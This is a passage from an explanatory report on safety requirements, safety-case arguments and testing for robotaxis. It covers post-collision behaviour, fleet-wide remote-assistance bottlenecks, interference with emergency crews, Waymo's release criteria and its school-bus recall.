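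The regulation also bars the ADS from resuming normal operation until self-checks or an operator have confirmed the vehicle's "safe operational state". This rule might not have stopped the car either. The pullover was arguably still part of the MRM, in which case the car had not resumed normal operation. The check also concerns the state of the vehicle, which can be in perfect working order with a person under it. The annex requires cameras that show a remote operator the vehicle's surroundings, but it does not require a view underneath the vehicle.

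The 2026 valet-parking rules come closer to what was needed. They require a "direct transfer" to the minimal risk condition (MRC) when the vehicle sustains recognised damage. However, hitting a person may leave no damage the car can recognise.

The missing requirement is that a car must not move after a collision until somebody or something has established that no person is under it or caught on it. In a form that engineers can build and check, it might read:

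- After any contact that could have involved a person, the vehicle stays still until a person at the scene, or a sensor designed for the purpose, confirms that the space under and around it is clear.
- If the ADS cannot tell what it hit, or loses track of a person who was close to the car just before the impact, it treats the collision as one involving a person.
- The developer lists the only exceptions, such as a fire in the car or a train approaching a level crossing, and defends each one in the safety case.

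The second point matters most because Cruise's ADS acted on a wrong classification. On a closed track, a tester can throw a dummy into the car's path from the next lane so that the dummy ends up low on the ground and partly under the car. The tester should then repeat the run while feeding the ADS a false "side impact" label. The car passes only if it stays still in both runs. In the second run, it should stay still because a pedestrian was in front of it a moment ago and has not reappeared.

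The delay from stopping after every trivial bump seems small, though a developer might object that the cars would block traffic. Even if contacts of every kind were ten times as common as Waymo's injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) and each kept the car still for 15 minutes, the delay would be less than two hours per million miles.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars sent requests at once that some waited a long time for an answer, and the stationary cars added to the congestion.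 The company suspended its service that evening. It later announced a software update that would give the cars information about the power cut so they could cross more decisively.

Each car's wait was reasonable on its own, since the signal was out, traffic was disorderly, and a cautious driver might also wait a few seconds for a second opinion. The trouble came from hundreds of cars with the same software meeting the same problem in the same hour and relying on the same people.

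Such a fleet can seize up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 800 cars on the road and 10 remote assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends 8 requests a minute. The assistants can handle 20, so only a few cars are waiting at any time.

In a power cut, each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer, so a queue builds up. It stops growing when so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. That happens when 400 cars are moving and 400 are waiting, each for about 20 minutes. In general, once the assistants are fully occupied, the number of stationary cars is

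*S* = *N* − *cT*

where *N* is the number of cars, *c* is the number of requests the assistants can answer per minute, and *T* is the number of minutes a car drives between requests.

A regulator could set a limit on *S*, such as 5% of the fleet, or 40 cars. To meet it, the company would need *cT* to be at least 760. It could have 19 assistants on duty instead of 10, or improve the software until each car needs help only once every 38 minutes. If it could do neither, it would have to take cars off the road before the queue formed. Testing one car at one dark signal would not show how many cars would be waiting, because that depends on the size of the fleet and the number of staff.

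In spring 2026, drafters were still revising the guidance on the UN duty to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The duty seems to suit a single vehicle better than a fleet. In October, the United Kingdom suggested that new requirements might cover what an ADS does when it expects remote support and none arrives, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The power cut suggests at least three:

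- A car that has had no answer within 30 seconds moves to a place where it does not block a junction or a traffic lane, or carries on by a documented rule that does not need an answer.
- In a simulation in which every traffic light in the ODD fails at once, no more than 5% of the fleet is waiting at any time, with the number of remote staff actually on duty at the quietest hour.
- The company stops sending out cars on new trips when the average wait for an answer exceeds one minute.

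The numbers are illustrative, and somebody would have to justify them. The simulation should also cover other events that affect many cars at once, such as an earthquake, a flood or the loss of the mobile network. Without the network, *c* falls to zero and every car that needs help has to wait.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Even one stopped car can do serious harm if it blocks a fire engine. When NHTSA demanded fixes from developers in July 2026, the US Department of Transportation called a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders" a danger to the public (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to drive stranded cars away (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

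A robotaxi that encounters hoses, flares and flashing lights it cannot interpret may well stop where it is. With its parking brake on and hazard lights flashing, it can satisfy many of the rules for a minimal risk condition (MRC) while blocking an ambulance behind it. The ordinary definition of an MRC contributes to the problem because it addresses the risk of a crash. BSI's wording, which includes "other loss", is better here because a patient who waits five more minutes for treatment can die without any collision.

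The developer has to keep the car out of the scene and get it out of the way if it ends up there. Keeping it out depends on recognising the scene early enough to turn off or stop short. At the EU's limit of 6 km/h, a stopped car needs only 18 seconds to move 30 metres, so most of the delay in clearing the scene is likely to come from obtaining permission.

Suppose a fire engine will arrive in 60 seconds. If remote staff take 20 seconds to answer a call and 15 to check the car's surroundings, the car is clear after 53 seconds. If they take 40 seconds to answer, the fire engine has to wait. In a citywide emergency like the power cut, the wait could be 20 minutes, when crews are busiest. So a crew needs a way to move the car that does not depend on remote staff, such as a hand signal or a spoken instruction that the ADS obeys. Letting firefighters drive the car is a useful last resort, but it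 takes someone away from the fire.

California law (Assembly Bill 1777) already requires manufacturers to direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes after emergency officials send an electronic notice. Compliance is easy to check, but two minutes may be too long if a car is already blocking the only way in.

A set of requirements based on the July demand could include these:

- The ADS recognises an active emergency scene, including one marked only by cones, flares or a person's gestures, from far enough away to stop outside it.
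- It never chooses a stopping place across the entrance to a fire station or hospital, or in the only lane that an emergency vehicle can use.
- If it is in the way, it begins to move within 10 seconds of a crew member's instruction, without help from remote staff.

Testers can check the first and third with a real crew on a closed track, in daylight and at night, in rain and smoke. They should vary the layout of the cones each time. For the second, they can trigger a failure as the car passes a fire station and see whether the car uses its remaining control to move clear of the exit.

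Claims Journal reports that NHTSA planned to meet developers about the problem. The agency's work on federal standards, which also follows incidents involving construction zones and school buses, is to start by identifying "behavioral competencies". Limits on time and distance would suit the legal requirement that tests be objective. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the topics proposed for the agency's voluntary guidance include emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

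The requirement to move for a fire crew can conflict with the requirement to stay still after hitting someone. A police officer who waves traffic past a crash may not know that a person is trapped under the robotaxi. The developer therefore has to rank staying still above moving. After a collision, the car should not respond to a general wave to traffic, but only to a separate, deliberate instruction from somebody beside it who has looked underneath. A tester can check the ranking by placing a dummy under the car after a staged collision and having an officer wave the car on from across the junction.

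## Building the safety argument

After a collision, a robotaxi has to stay still in case someone is underneath it, but it also has to move if a fire crew needs the road. In the safety case, the developer explains how such requirements fit together and why they make the car acceptably safe. Passing tests isn't enough, because the developer still has to argue that they were the right tests and that there were enough of them.

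### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. They began with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people support claims they cannot prove with certainty. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a document from Britain's assessment of university research, industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. The team therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a method for breaking large engineering goals into smaller ones.

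A GSN diagram has four main elements:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the vehicle does not hold up an ambulance".
- A strategy explains how narrower goals support a broader one, for example by dealing with each hazard in turn.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context fixes the meaning of the terms, including which vehicle the claim covers and what counts as safe.

A safety case author states the top goal, defines its terms, chooses a strategy and writes narrower goals. The author then repeats these steps for each narrower goal until evidence can support every goal at the bottom. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top goal is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The three goals below it each address one hazard from the developer's log: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high,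 and infection. The argument depends on that log being complete, because no goal would cover a hazard missing from it, such as overheating.

Hawkins separates the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the evidence is trustworthy. For a car, the claim that the ADS detects cyclists belongs in the first argument, and the training of the people who labelled the test images belongs in the second. Arguments that mix the two are often long and rambling, and readers lose track of how the design reduces the risk.

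The third version of the notation, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), added a way to diagram doubts as well as support. Hawkins distinguishes rebuttals, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting challenges, which give a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim but leave open whether the claim is true.

### A fragment on lives inside and outside the car

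The EU's clause on people outside the vehicle, which says their lives must not rank below those of people inside, makes a good test of the notation because it is an ethical rule with no number in it. A developer might begin like this:

- **Top goal:** In critical situations within its ODD, the ADS does not subordinate the lives of people outside the vehicle to the lives of people inside.
- **Context:** "Does not subordinate" means that the ADS gives a risk to someone outside at least as much weight as an equal risk to an occupant.
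- **Strategy:** Show that the planner weighs the risks properly, that perception tells it whom to consider, and that the tests would have exposed a bias.

The table gives the narrower goals, with invented evidence.

| Goal | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: the planner never gives an occupant's risk more weight than an equal risk outside | Review of the planner's cost formula; 500 simulated scenes in which testers swap the two people's risks and find no bias | A separate penalty for hard braking protects the occupants' comfort at a pedestrian's expense |
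| Perception: the ADS detects people outside early enough to protect them | Rates of late or missed detection for each group of road users, by day and night | The people who labelled the test images overlooked the same dark figures as the detector |
| Testing: the scenes include real conflicts between people inside and outside | A catalogue of conflicts drawn from crash records; track runs that match the simulation | In most scenes, one path is best for everyone, so a biased planner would also pass |

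With no failures in 500 scenes, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the planner shows a bias in fewer than 0.6% of such scenes. But if only 50 of the scenes gave the planner a real choice between the two people, the other 450 provide no evidence about bias, and the bound rises to 6%. The smaller sample undercuts the planning claim without showing that it is false. A recording of the car steering towards a cyclist to spare its passenger a smaller risk would rebut the claim.

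The top goal can fail even if the developer answers every doubt in the table. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), by MISRA, a British-based vehicle software consortium, gives two general reasons. Parts that are safe separately can interact in unsafe ways, and one party can make wrong assumptions about another's work.

Suppose the detector reports 50% confidence that a half-hidden shape is a pedestrian, although such shapes are pedestrians 90% of the time. One path would expose a pedestrian there to a risk of 0.002, and the other would expose the passenger to a risk of 0.0015. The planner multiplies the pedestrian's risk by 50%, gets 0.001, and chooses the path that endangers the pedestrian. Multiplying by 90% would have given the correct figure of 0.0018, so the planner should have chosen the other path.

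The detector reported the pedestrian, and the planner treated the numbers it received impartially, so both can pass their tests. The bias arises because the car's software always treats the passenger's presence as certain but may give the pedestrian's a lower probability. The developer therefore needs a fourth goal, which is that the detector's confidence matches how often people are present.

### How Waymo structures its case

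Waymo's top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which it divides by type of hazard. Favarò and colleagues give a blind spot caused by a sensor's placement as an example of an architectural hazard. Driving too close to other people is a behavioural hazard. Operational hazards arise from running the service, as when a stranger gets into a car or someone secures cargo badly. The categories overlap, and a developer can often reduce a risk in more than one way. If a sensor's view is often blocked, for example, the developer could move the sensor or make the car slow down.

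For behavioural hazards, Waymo sorts its acceptance criteria along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one that somebody else starts
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the ADS is working normally or with a fault
- whether the criterion judges single events or rates over many events

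Leaving severity aside, these dimensions give 24 combinations (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). The comparison with NIEON, Waymo's attentive reference driver, covers only the one in which the ADS is working normally, responds to someone else's mistake and tries to avoid a collision, and Waymo judges the results in aggregate. Laying the criteria out this way makes gaps easier to see. In the Santa Monica case, for instance, the car's approach speed is a matter of avoiding conflicts, which the NIEON comparison doesn't cover, so another method has to.

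Waymo writes its argument in tables rather than GSN so that employees can use and maintain it. For each criterion, Waymo argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the ADS meets it. The tables also have columns for limitations and counter-arguments, which Waymo added to combat confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. In the counter-argument column, Waymo names alternative approaches and explains why it rejected them. Explaining these choices is useful, but narrower than looking for facts that would make the claim false.

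The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of the teams that developed the methods and run them. Experts check the text, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so their review falls short of the outside assessment Consumer Reports has asked for.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready.

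| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether staff have completed the hazard analyses and met the resulting requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its checks, and the risk from any that do not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the ADS compares with a reference driver when others cause a conflict |
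| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the ADS follows traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often staff still discover new situations of this kind |
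| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and suspend the service if necessary |

Several of these criteria assess the company's processes rather than the car's driving. The criterion on impeded progress covers harm that crash figures miss, but Waymo had published it before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A fleet can have a low average rate of improper stops and still have a day when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason.

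At Waymo, the expert in charge of each method reports how the release performed against targets set in advance, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo does not use a formula to combine the results. Some criteria carry more weight than others, but none dominates, and new ones usually begin as background information. Missing a single target seldom leads Waymo to judge the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

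This leaves Waymo free to approve a release that does well on overall collisions but misses its target for vulnerable road users. If Waymo treated each criterion as a separate constraint, as Koopman recommends, it would have to fix the problem first. Waymo has a fair reason to avoid a strict rule, since with twelve noisy measurements even a good release will sometimes miss a target by chance. A reasonable compromise would let the Board overrule a missed target only if it gave a written reason that a regulator could read. However, Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure.

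The Board also decides how to deploy a release. It can keep the cars out of dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap reduces the number of people the fleet is likely to hurt, but a pedestrian who meets one of the cars is in as much danger as before. A cap is therefore a sensible response to uncertainty but a poor response to a fault Waymo knows about.

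### Aurora's framework and the Braunschweig structure

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published its framework as a tree of claims. It divides the top claim into five parts: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. "Fail-safe" corresponds roughly to Waymo's criteria for driving with a fault. Trustworthiness is harder to match because Waymo divides its case by hazard and covers the company's conduct mainly through its criteria for processes.

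Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that the public version of Aurora's safety case is meant to communicate with outsiders and attaches no evidence to its claims. Waymo has published much more about its methods and results, but not its completed argument. So readers can check whether Aurora's claims fit together and whether some of Waymo's methods are sound, but they can't follow either company's case from the top claim down to the evidence.

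Loba and colleagues, a team from the Technical University of Braunschweig, the lorry maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, propose a general structure for such cases. They derive ten requirements from the literature and their own experience, and build the case from these parts:

- The product argument shows that the vehicle itself poses no unreasonable risk.
- The process argument shows that the organisation is capable of building and maintaining such a vehicle, and includes its safety culture.
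- The compliance and conformity arguments, which support the process argument, cover binding laws and voluntary standards.
- The context argument explains the system and the company's terms to outsiders.
- The soundness argument gives reasons to trust the reasoning itself, such as independent reviews and a record of doubts.

The last two add most to an ordinary safety argument. In the fragment above, the context argument would have to justify the chosen meaning of "subordinate", and the soundness argument would include the fact that only 50 scenes offered a real choice. Loba and colleagues point out that legal texts are often open to interpretation and that few court rulings yet show how they apply to automated vehicles. To argue compliance, someone therefore has to translate the law into engineering requirements, and the safety case should show how they did it. Loba's team built a full argument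 along these lines for a driverless lorry project but has published only its outline.

### An argument about ethics

A car can be safe and still treat people unfairly. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces safety with ethical acceptability as the top claim of the argument. It defines a system as acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

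Their GSN template uses four principles from medical ethics. Beneficence requires that people benefit, non-maleficence requires that nobody suffers unjustified harm, and respect for autonomy requires that people keep enough control over their own lives. The developer records the findings for each of these three principles in a table. The fourth principle, justice, takes priority and requires that the combined distribution of benefits, harms and control be fair. Transparency supports all four, because reviewers need to know how the developer made its decisions and how the system works.

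Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. A simplified version of the three tables might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury; loss of privacy | The car may pick up strangers they would rather avoid |
| Pedestrians | Safer traffic; cleaner air | Injury; cameras that film them | They can't opt out of meeting the cars |
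| Taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work | They may have little say in the decision |

The justice argument first rules out imposing risk on any group that gets no benefit, so this service fails until someone offers the taxi drivers retraining, other work or compensation. If that is impossible, the operator should not deploy the cars. The developer then checks whether the service entrenches existing inequalities, for example by being inaccessible to disabled people. Finally, representatives of the affected groups and experts from several fields adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. The procedure comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it reflective equilibrium. In it, people move back and forth between their intuitions, general principles and practical facts until these fit together.

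The template covers what a safety case leaves out. The EU clause protects pedestrians when a life is in danger, but it doesn't address why they should accept the cars in their streets at all. Menon and Alexander's ethics assurance case deals mainly with how a design trades one risk against another, whereas Porter and colleagues also consider lost work, privacy and consent.

But the standard is very demanding, and "reasonably" leaves a lot to judgement. A developer has an interest in finding the objections to its own service unreasonable, and Porter and colleagues warn that rich and powerful participants could dominate the discussion. They also leave open how to measure harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy, and how much of each is tolerable. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the template to an AI voice agent in healthcare. For robotaxis, the template seems better suited to a city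 deciding whether to license a service than to a vehicle authority, which probably cannot refuse approval on the grounds that taxi drivers went uncompensated.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

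Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the Nimrod's safety case riddled with errors. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. So they treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the fire risks.

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it couldn't rule out a rare fire. Developers of driverless cars could easily make the same mistake. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in which its car dragged a woman might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a fleet could drive several million miles without such a collision even if every car had the fault. To find out whether a developer has gathered only favourable evidence, a reviewer can ask which tests failed and what the developer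 changed as a result. If the developer reports hundreds of passes and no failures, somebody has probably left the failures out. The reviewer should also check whether the developer set each pass mark before it saw the results.

A developer can also make its evidence look favourable by wording a claim narrowly. Suppose people expect a car to protect children who run into the road, but the developer has tested it only with a dummy moving at 5 km/h. The developer can claim that the ADS "avoids pedestrians crossing at up to 5 km/h". This claim is true and the tests fully support it, but it does not cover a running child. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down what the claim should cover before looking at the tests.

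The context can narrow a claim in the same way. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives from camera images and can follow instructions in ordinary language. Their templates for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones would be useful for real cars. However, the top claim that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use" has a context note stating that the system runs in a simulator. They require it to accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect penalty points. Quoting the top claim without that note would badly overstate what the case supports.

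Unwritten assumptions are harder to find. The company may assume that the city repaints faded lane markings, while the city assumes that the cars don't need them. MISRA notes that no single organisation is responsible for checking that such assumptions agree. A reviewer can test each step in the argument by trying to imagine a case in which every narrower claim is true but the broader one is false, as with the half-hidden pedestrian. If such a case is easy to imagine, the argument is incomplete.

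The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still contained errors, so a reviewer should look at what the independent advisers did. If their objections have never changed a design or delayed a release, they have probably had little influence. It also matters who pays them and whether they can see the raw data.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. According to Hawkins, she objects that they encourage confirmation bias, often come too late to affect the design, and turn into paperwork. Confirmation bias may be inherent in the method, because an author who starts from the claim that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence to support it. Waymo cites a similar criticism of GSN's tree structure and concedes that the criticism may apply to its own tables.

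Hawkins accepts that these problems are common but thinks better practice can solve them. In his method, the team writing the safety case treats the top claim as something to investigate and looks for challenges to each level of the argument before adding the next. They start while engineers can still change the design, and independent reviewers examine the case later. Haddon-Cave did not reject safety cases either. He called the Nimrod case virtually worthless as a safety tool, but concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

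That defence is plausible, but it can't settle the question, because if every safety case that misses a danger counts as badly made, no accident could ever count against the method. Evidence of results would be more persuasive. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a defender of safety cases in the offshore industry, replies that Leveson's criticism does not fit the published data, for example from the North Sea. But even a large fall in accidents there would be hard to attribute to safety cases, because Britain also gave offshore safety to a different regulator after Piper Alpha.

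Waymo's record has a similar limitation. The company was already using its main testing methods when it began to write them up as a formal safety case, so its low injury rate is better evidence for the methods than for the written argument. Favarò and colleagues caution against inferring the quality of an automated driving system from the quality of its safety argument.

A developer could gather more direct evidence by logging each hazard that people discovered while writing or reviewing the safety argument, what the engineers changed, and whether they had already found the hazard in ordinary testing. If several companies gave such logs to a regulator, the regulator could see whether writing the case uncovers hazards or mostly describes work that the engineers would have done anyway.

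## Testing the claims before and after release

Most of the evidence for a safety argument comes from tests and from records of driving after release. Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi protects children getting on and off a school bus. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. The developer has to turn that duty into situations it can stage, each with a clear pass or fail result.

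### From a requirement to a set of scenarios

In the basic scenario, a bus stops, its red lights flash, an arm with a stop sign swings out from its side, and the robotaxi approaches. The developer then decides what to vary:

- the robotaxi's approach: from behind, head-on or from a side street
- its speed when the lights start to flash: five values from 20 to 60 km/h
- its distance from the bus at that moment: five values from 20 to 100 metres
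- how long the arm stays out: 10, 30, 60 or 120 seconds
- what other traffic does: it stops, it drives past the bus, it queues behind the robotaxi, or an ambulance arrives
- visibility: daylight, dusk or rain at night

These values give 3,600 combinations. The developer also needs pass conditions, such as these:

- The car stops at least 5 metres from the bus.
- It does not move until the red lights are off and the arm is back in.
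- It does not move after that if a child is still in the road.

If the test ended as soon as the car stopped, it would check only the first condition. The developer also has to deal with runs in which no car could stop in time. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs more than 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so it can't stop for lights that come on 20 metres ahead. A careful driver would already have slowed down behind a bus that was pulling over, so it is better to start such runs earlier, while the bus is still moving, than to leave them out.

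At ten minutes each, 3,600 runs would take 600 hours on a test track, so the developer divides the work.

| Method | Use in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs every combination after each software update | Simulated buses, children and drivers may not behave like real ones |
| Test track | Repeats a few dozen combinations with a real bus and child-sized dummies | Slow, and limited to situations somebody has thought of |
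| Public road | Shows what real buses and drivers do | Rare events take a long time to appear, and real people bear the risk |

### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests its system's response to conflicts that someone else starts and that require urgent evasive action. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company designs such tests using published research, its own road experience and systematic methods, and simulates thousands of scenarios in which the car must brake or steer immediately to avoid a collision.

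Staff add new scenarios as they identify them. Waymo argues that, after more than ten years of road testing, the collection converges on a representative set for each ODD. Waymo scores the ADS on collisions and serious injuries and compares the results with those of a reference driver, currently NIEON, a model of an attentive driver.

An overall score of this kind depends on how much weight each type of conflict gets. The figures in this example are invented, and the last two columns give the share of scenarios that end in a collision.

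| Conflict | Share of conflicts on the road | Reference driver | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| Another car runs a red light | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| A pedestrian runs out | 10% | 30% | 40% |

If the developer weights each conflict by how often it happens, the reference driver collides in 15% of cases and the ADS in 10.6%, so the ADS passes comfortably. With equal weights, the figures are 20% and 19%, so the ADS barely passes. Under both weightings, the ADS is worse than the reference driver at avoiding pedestrians, which a single score would not show.

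The method covers only conflicts that other people start, so a good result is weak evidence that a robotaxi will wait for a stopped school bus.

### Arguing that the scenarios cover enough

No developer can test everything, so it has to explain in the safety case why the chosen scenarios are enough. Under a proposed explanation of the UN rules from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a manufacturer can assess coverage by the operating environment, the behavioural competencies the car needs, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of these is enough on its own, and the explanation also mentions how they depend on each other.

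Those dependencies matter because faults often appear only in combinations. If each of the four had ten possible values, ten tests could include every value once, but covering every pair of values would take 100 tests, and covering every combination of all four would take 10,000. A developer could truthfully report that it had tested side streets, school buses and children on foot without having tested all three together.

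Recorded driving can help developers estimate how often a fleet will meet a new kind of conflict. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events to estimate the chance that the next event will be of an unrecorded kind. Suppose a developer has sorted 20,000 recorded conflicts into 600 kinds, 40 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next conflict is of a new kind is then about 40 in 20,000, or 1 in 500. A fleet with 50 conflicts a day would meet a new kind about every ten days. The estimate is a useful check on a claim that a collection has converged, but it depends on how finely the developer sorts the conflicts, and it no longer holds when the fleet moves to a new city.

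The UN guidance largely lets manufacturers decide how much testing is required. An April 2026 proposal addressed what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, which is how the ADS responds when it cannot continue driving normally. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they test and how many, but it removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. In August, drafters proposed deleting guidance on criticality analysis, which assesses how close a situation comes to causing harm. They pointed manufacturers to general guidelines from 2024 instead. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters had considered several options, but none achieved consensus.

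The number of test scenarios can reasonably vary, since a shuttle on a fixed route needs fewer than a robotaxi. But without a common way of calculating sample sizes, two manufacturers could offer very different evidence for the same claim. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 passes without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 10%, while 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the car will meet. If engineers choose the scenarios by hand, the developer has to argue that they are at least as hard as ordinary driving.

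### Showing that a simulator is credible

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN guidance includes a framework for assessing whether simulations are credible. The basic check is to run the same scenario on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. Suppose the car's simulated and real stopping points differ by at most 0.6 metres over 20 pairs of runs. The developer can allow for this error by requiring the simulated car to stop 5.6 metres from the bus instead of 5.

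Some errors are too large for this. Suppose that, with the sun low behind the bus, the real car recognises the flashing lights from 62 metres but the simulated car recognises them from 80. At 40 km/h, the simulated car has an extra 1.6 seconds to react. The simulator still provides good evidence about braking, but the developer should not use it to test driving in low sun until engineers have corrected the camera model.

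The developer should make these comparisons with runs that engineers did not use to adjust the simulator. Waymo calibrates its simulator to data from years of development. This helps it match familiar roads, but any model tends to look more accurate on the data used to tune it. The developer should also check how the simulator represents other road users. If it replays a recorded drive, the other drivers repeat their original actions, even if the robotaxi now brakes much earlier and a real driver behind it would have reacted.

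### Indicators and reports after release

Even very good tests will miss something, so a developer keeps checking its claims once the cars are in service. A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured in operation that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the claim that the cars wait for stopped school buses, the indicator could be the number of stopped buses the cars illegally pass for every 10,000 they meet.

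The developer also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the safety case allows one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week. The developer would then expect one illegal pass every two weeks, and could set the alarm to go off at three or more in a week. Chance alone would set it off about once every 16 months. If a software update made the cars ten times worse, the alarm would have an 88% chance of going off within the first week.

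When the alarm goes off, the developer should act on the claim as well as the software:

1. It treats the claim as unsupported, along with every broader claim that depends on it.
2. It restricts the service so that safety no longer depends on the claim, for example by keeping cars off school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day.
3. Engineers find the cause, correct it, and add the situation to the test scenarios.
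4. It lifts the restriction only when new evidence supports the claim as strongly as the safety case requires.

The last step takes time because supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 encounters with school buses without a failure. A fleet in normal service would have that many in six weeks, but a restricted fleet meets no school buses, so the developer has to gather the evidence in simulation or with trained drivers in the cars, ready to brake. A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to skip this step and treat the new software as proof that it has solved the problem.

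The UN rules also require reports to the authorities on matters ranging from critical occurrences to longer-term trends, and the guidance supplies templates with thresholds. Drafters have struggled to decide when poor performance without a crash must be reported. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal covers problems that affect the car's ability to drive within its ODD and arise from events that present an unreasonable risk or go beyond "expected variability". It also deletes references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for hazard exposure.

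Those deletions seem unwise, because a shrinking margin can be the earliest warning. If cars that used to stop 5 metres from a bus start stopping at 1 metre, nobody has been hurt and the cars may not have broken any law. The general wording might still cover the change, but the manufacturer would have a lot of say in how much variability it had expected.

### Waymo cars and school buses

In September 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo described the problem in a form it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall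 Report 25E084* (2025), which dates the first known event to 22 September.

Waymo found that event through its own monitoring. In October, engineers looking into a rising rate of illegal passes identified the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee approved releasing a correction outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

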